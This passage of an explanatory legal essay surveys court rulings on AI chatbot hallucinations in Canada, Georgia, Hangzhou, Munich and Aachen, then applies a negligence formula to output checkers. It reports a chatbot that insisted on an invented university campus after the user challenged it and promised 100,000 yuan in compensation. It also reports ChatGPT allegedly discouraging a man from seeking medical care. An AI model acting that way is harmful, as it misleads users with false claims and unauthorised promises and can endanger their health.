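Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 based on the fares and taxes the tribunal listed, but it made two addition errors of C$10 each.

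### Warnings and fault in Georgia

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. A case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI*, reports that Riehl recognised the error, checked the real complaint and did not publish the claim.

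Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court refused to dismiss the suit at an early stage (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several separate grounds.

The first concerned how a reader would understand the text. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports the finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. Warnings were important to this finding, and MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Cason noted ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information".

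The second ground was fault. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented OpenAI, argued that the company was not even negligent, because it led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about those that remained. The firm says the judge adopted all its arguments. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) confirms that Walters failed to show ordinary negligence.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information. Walters cited the company's warnings as evidence of this, arguing in a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* that no defendant could show "more awareness that it was circulating false information".

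This argument has some force, since a company cannot warn of errors and then deny knowing that they occur. But knowing that some answers are wrong is different from knowing that a particular one is. A newspaper that prints corrections every week knows that tomorrow's edition will probably contain a mistake, but not which article it will be in. Walters's argument would be much stronger if someone had reported the false claim to OpenAI and it had done nothing.

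Finally, Walters had not shown any harm for which OpenAI owed damages.

Each ground counted against Walters, so the result does not show how much the safeguards alone mattered. The warnings were also unusually effective because the only known reader, Riehl, was a journalist who had seen them and checked the source. If he had believed the answer and published it, OpenAI's defense would have been weaker on the first and last grounds. The MyCity evidence gives little reason to assume that other readers would be as careful.

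Doing more than the rest of the industry is also weak evidence that a developer took enough care, because the whole industry could have left out a cheap and effective check.

### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot invented a campus of a real university and insisted that the campus existed even after Liang objected. When Liang presented evidence, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

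Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites the court's own notice. The January date must be wrong, because the court published that notice on 29 December 2025 and announced in it that the judgment had already taken effect.

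The court first decided that the promise did not bind the developer. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration, and the chatbot was not the developer's agent or messenger. There was no evidence that the developer had programmed it to offer compensation. The court added that a user could not reasonably rely on such a promise because generated text is so unpredictable.

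The court then chose fault-based liability, where the user has to show that the company did something wrong, over strict product liability, where a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. It reasoned that a chatbot is a service without fixed quality standards that an inspector could test. It also thought that strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation.

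The developer's safeguards were therefore central to the case. CTILS describes three duties:

| Subject | What the court expects | What the developer had done |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or illegal content | Strict review | Not at issue in this case |
| Warnings | Prominent notices that AI wrote the text and that it may be wrong, with extra warnings on questions of personal or property safety | Put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface |
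| Accuracy | The technical measures that are usual in the industry, and more for services such as healthcare or counselling | Completed the required security assessments and added several layers of guardrails |

The court concluded that the developer had taken reasonable care. Liang had also shown no actual harm, because the false information had not affected any later decision. Neither side appealed.

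Under this standard, the court considers a provider's efforts and does not require a particular error rate. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but the court did not read this as a guarantee of correct answers. Ivy Liang gives retrieval as an example of a reasonable safeguard, although the legal research tools that used it still made many mistakes. The judgment was not public when CTILS described it, so outsiders could not tell which guardrails the court had found persuasive or whether anyone had measured their effect.

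The ruling may offer less protection to companies that use chatbots for customer support. Liang asked a general chatbot about a campus its developer did not run, while Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares on its own website. Relying on the airline's answer is much more reasonable. The Hangzhou court also found no evidence that the developer had used the chatbot to communicate its own intentions. A customer could argue that a furniture shop does exactly that when it instructs its chatbot to explain the shop's returns policy.

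### Google's own statements in Munich

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a German publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted the suggestion, they saw an AI Overview, a model-written summary above the ordinary search results. One overview stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

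The system had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses. The source Google listed first was a law firm's article that mentioned neither of them.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and Google asked for further information more than three weeks after the first complaint. By then, a search on 10 February had produced a similar overview.

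The publishers asked Munich's regional court for an interim injunction, a temporary ban issued before a full trial. In its judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), the court applied a rule that lets a person demand that whoever causes an unlawful interference stop it, even if they are not at fault. A search engine that merely lists other people's pages usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google argued that the same limited duty covered its overviews.

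The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews had summarised and evaluated the search results in new wording, and had added claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also reasoned that people need search results to navigate the internet but can manage without an AI summary. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the case applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

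Google argued that readers could check the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that having to check every link would make the feature much less useful, which was also the problem with New York's disclaimer.

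A more prominent warning might have weakened part of this reasoning, but it probably would not have changed the outcome, because the text would still have been Google's own statement and would still have harmed the publishers' reputation.

The court also held that Google could have checked the overview, at least by comparing it with its source pages. Such a comparison is essentially a groundedness check, and it would probably have caught the invented connection to the other businesses.

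But a groundedness check would not have been enough for every claim, because an overview can be faithful to its sources and still break the law. The overview also stated that the publisher failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. Google had to show that this was true and could not. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as evidence.

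Google also argued that the overviews had changed and the disputed texts no longer appeared. This argument failed too, because Google had not signed a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the claims would return.

The court banned most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban two others, including the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because they had not shown that it was false. The case was about stopping the statements, so the court awarded no damages.

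Google told The Decoder in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that it designed the overviews to "reflect" information on the web and that the overwhelming majority were accurate. The accuracy claim may well be true, but under this rule a high overall accuracy rate is no defence for a particular false statement. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal, which appears to be pending.

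### The German rulings that followed

A second German court ruled against Google on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which concerned AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. A doctor and former professor found that AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction, suspension from work and employment disputes to him. He told Google the same day, but the company declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed to resolve the matter.

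The regional court in Aachen banned the statements less than four weeks after the doctor found them. It followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for its AI's answers, and also relied on the fact that Google knew about the error and had refused to correct it. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises companies with their own chatbots to set up a working process for checking complaints and removing false statements.

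The Aachen court believed that Google could easily have checked the statements. It wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have concluded that the statements were false. That may have been true here, but asking a model to judge a complaint is a poor general method, because models often accept false premises and might also accept a false complaint. Comparing the disputed answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is much safer.

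The Munich judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone had reported it. They did not need to decide, because the publishers had reported theirs and Google still had not checked it. A higher court could therefore adopt this milder rule and still uphold the injunction. The rule would give a defence to providers that investigated complaints quickly, but not to those that ignored them.

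Google won two other German cases. In a trademark case on 1 June 2026, a perfume brand objected to AI answers that listed cheaper "scent twins". LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted that the system generates each answer anew, so nobody can reliably repeat it. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, and it gave weight to how the answers reflected the search results and linked each statement to one of them. Staying close to the sources helped Google, but the ruling does not contradict the one in Munich, which dealt with a different legal question.

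In the earlier case, plastic surgeons objected to an AI overview about an operation. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that a Frankfurt court rejected their application in September 2025 because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". But the judges thought that a wrong overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses.

### Where safeguards decide the outcome

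| Ruling | Main legal question | Effect of safeguards and warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2024 | Did the airline take reasonable care? | Could have helped, but the airline gave no evidence of any | C$650.88 in damages |
| Georgia, 2025 | Would a reader take the text as fact, and was OpenAI at fault? | Helped OpenAI on both points | OpenAI won |
| Hangzhou, 2025 | Was the developer at fault, and did the user suffer harm? | Showed reasonable care | Developer won |
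| Munich, 2026 | Was the unlawful statement Google's own? | No defence | Injunction against Google |

Part of the difference comes from what the plaintiffs wanted. Moffatt, Walters and Liang asked for money, while the publishers wanted Google to stop spreading false claims. It is reasonable to require that even of a careful company, just as a newspaper should correct an honest mistake. If the publishers sued for damages, Google's precautions would probably matter more.

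The position of the injured person matters too. A chatbot can warn its users, but the doctor in Aachen already knew the facts of his own career, and the people who could be misled were his patients and colleagues. Walters was in a similar position, yet he lost partly because of warnings given to somebody else. This makes the Georgia ruling the hardest to reconcile with the German ones.

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai concludes from Chinese, American and German cases that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. The courts' reasoning supports this conclusion better than the outcomes do, since the providers in Georgia and Hangzhou won. Even in those cases, the companies had to defend what they had done to prevent errors.

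None of the four courts put a number on reasonable care. A well-known formula from a US judgment of 1947 gives an idea of how one could. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, and the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

A checker removes only some errors, so the right-hand side of the formula becomes the loss it would prevent. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 100 are wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer £20. A checker that catches 80% of the wrong answers would prevent £1,600 of losses. If it also blocks 4% of the right answers, that adds 396 blocked conversations, for a total of 476. If checking costs 2p per answer and an employee handles each blocked conversation for £4, the burden is £2,104, which is more than the loss prevented, so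 by this formula the shop could leave the checker out.

At a clinic where a wrong answer costs a patient £200, the same checker would prevent £16,000 of losses, and leaving it out would be negligent. The Hangzhou court's higher standard for healthcare follows the same logic. A checker with fewer false alarms would also change the result for the shop, because false alarms account for most of the cost.

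A company can only make such an argument if it has measured its error rate and kept the results. Ivy Liang recommends keeping incident logs and old versions of user warnings for this purpose. These records can also show that a company knew about an error and did nothing, which is a good reason to act on the findings. Air Canada's case shows that having no evidence is also risky.

Legislators can also limit defences. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that represented OpenAI against Walters, explains that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail under this law, but evidence of testing would still be useful.

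All four rulings have limited authority. DLA Piper points out that neither the Canadian nor the German decision came from a high-level court, and the other two were also first-instance decisions.

### Pending claims over medical advice

Courts may soon have to consider more serious harm. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and putting profit before safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

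These allegations do not establish what ChatGPT wrote or whether it affected Winters's decisions. If Winters can prove them, the case will differ from those of Walters and Liang, who could not show that a false answer had harmed them. OpenAI's warnings could still matter, for example if the company argues that Winters should have seen a doctor anyway.

Other pending suits against AI companies allege harm to mental health. According to DLA Piper, these rely mainly on product liability, the approach the Hangzhou court rejected. Under strict product liability, the main question is whether the product was defective, so evidence that the developer was careful may not be enough to avoid liability.
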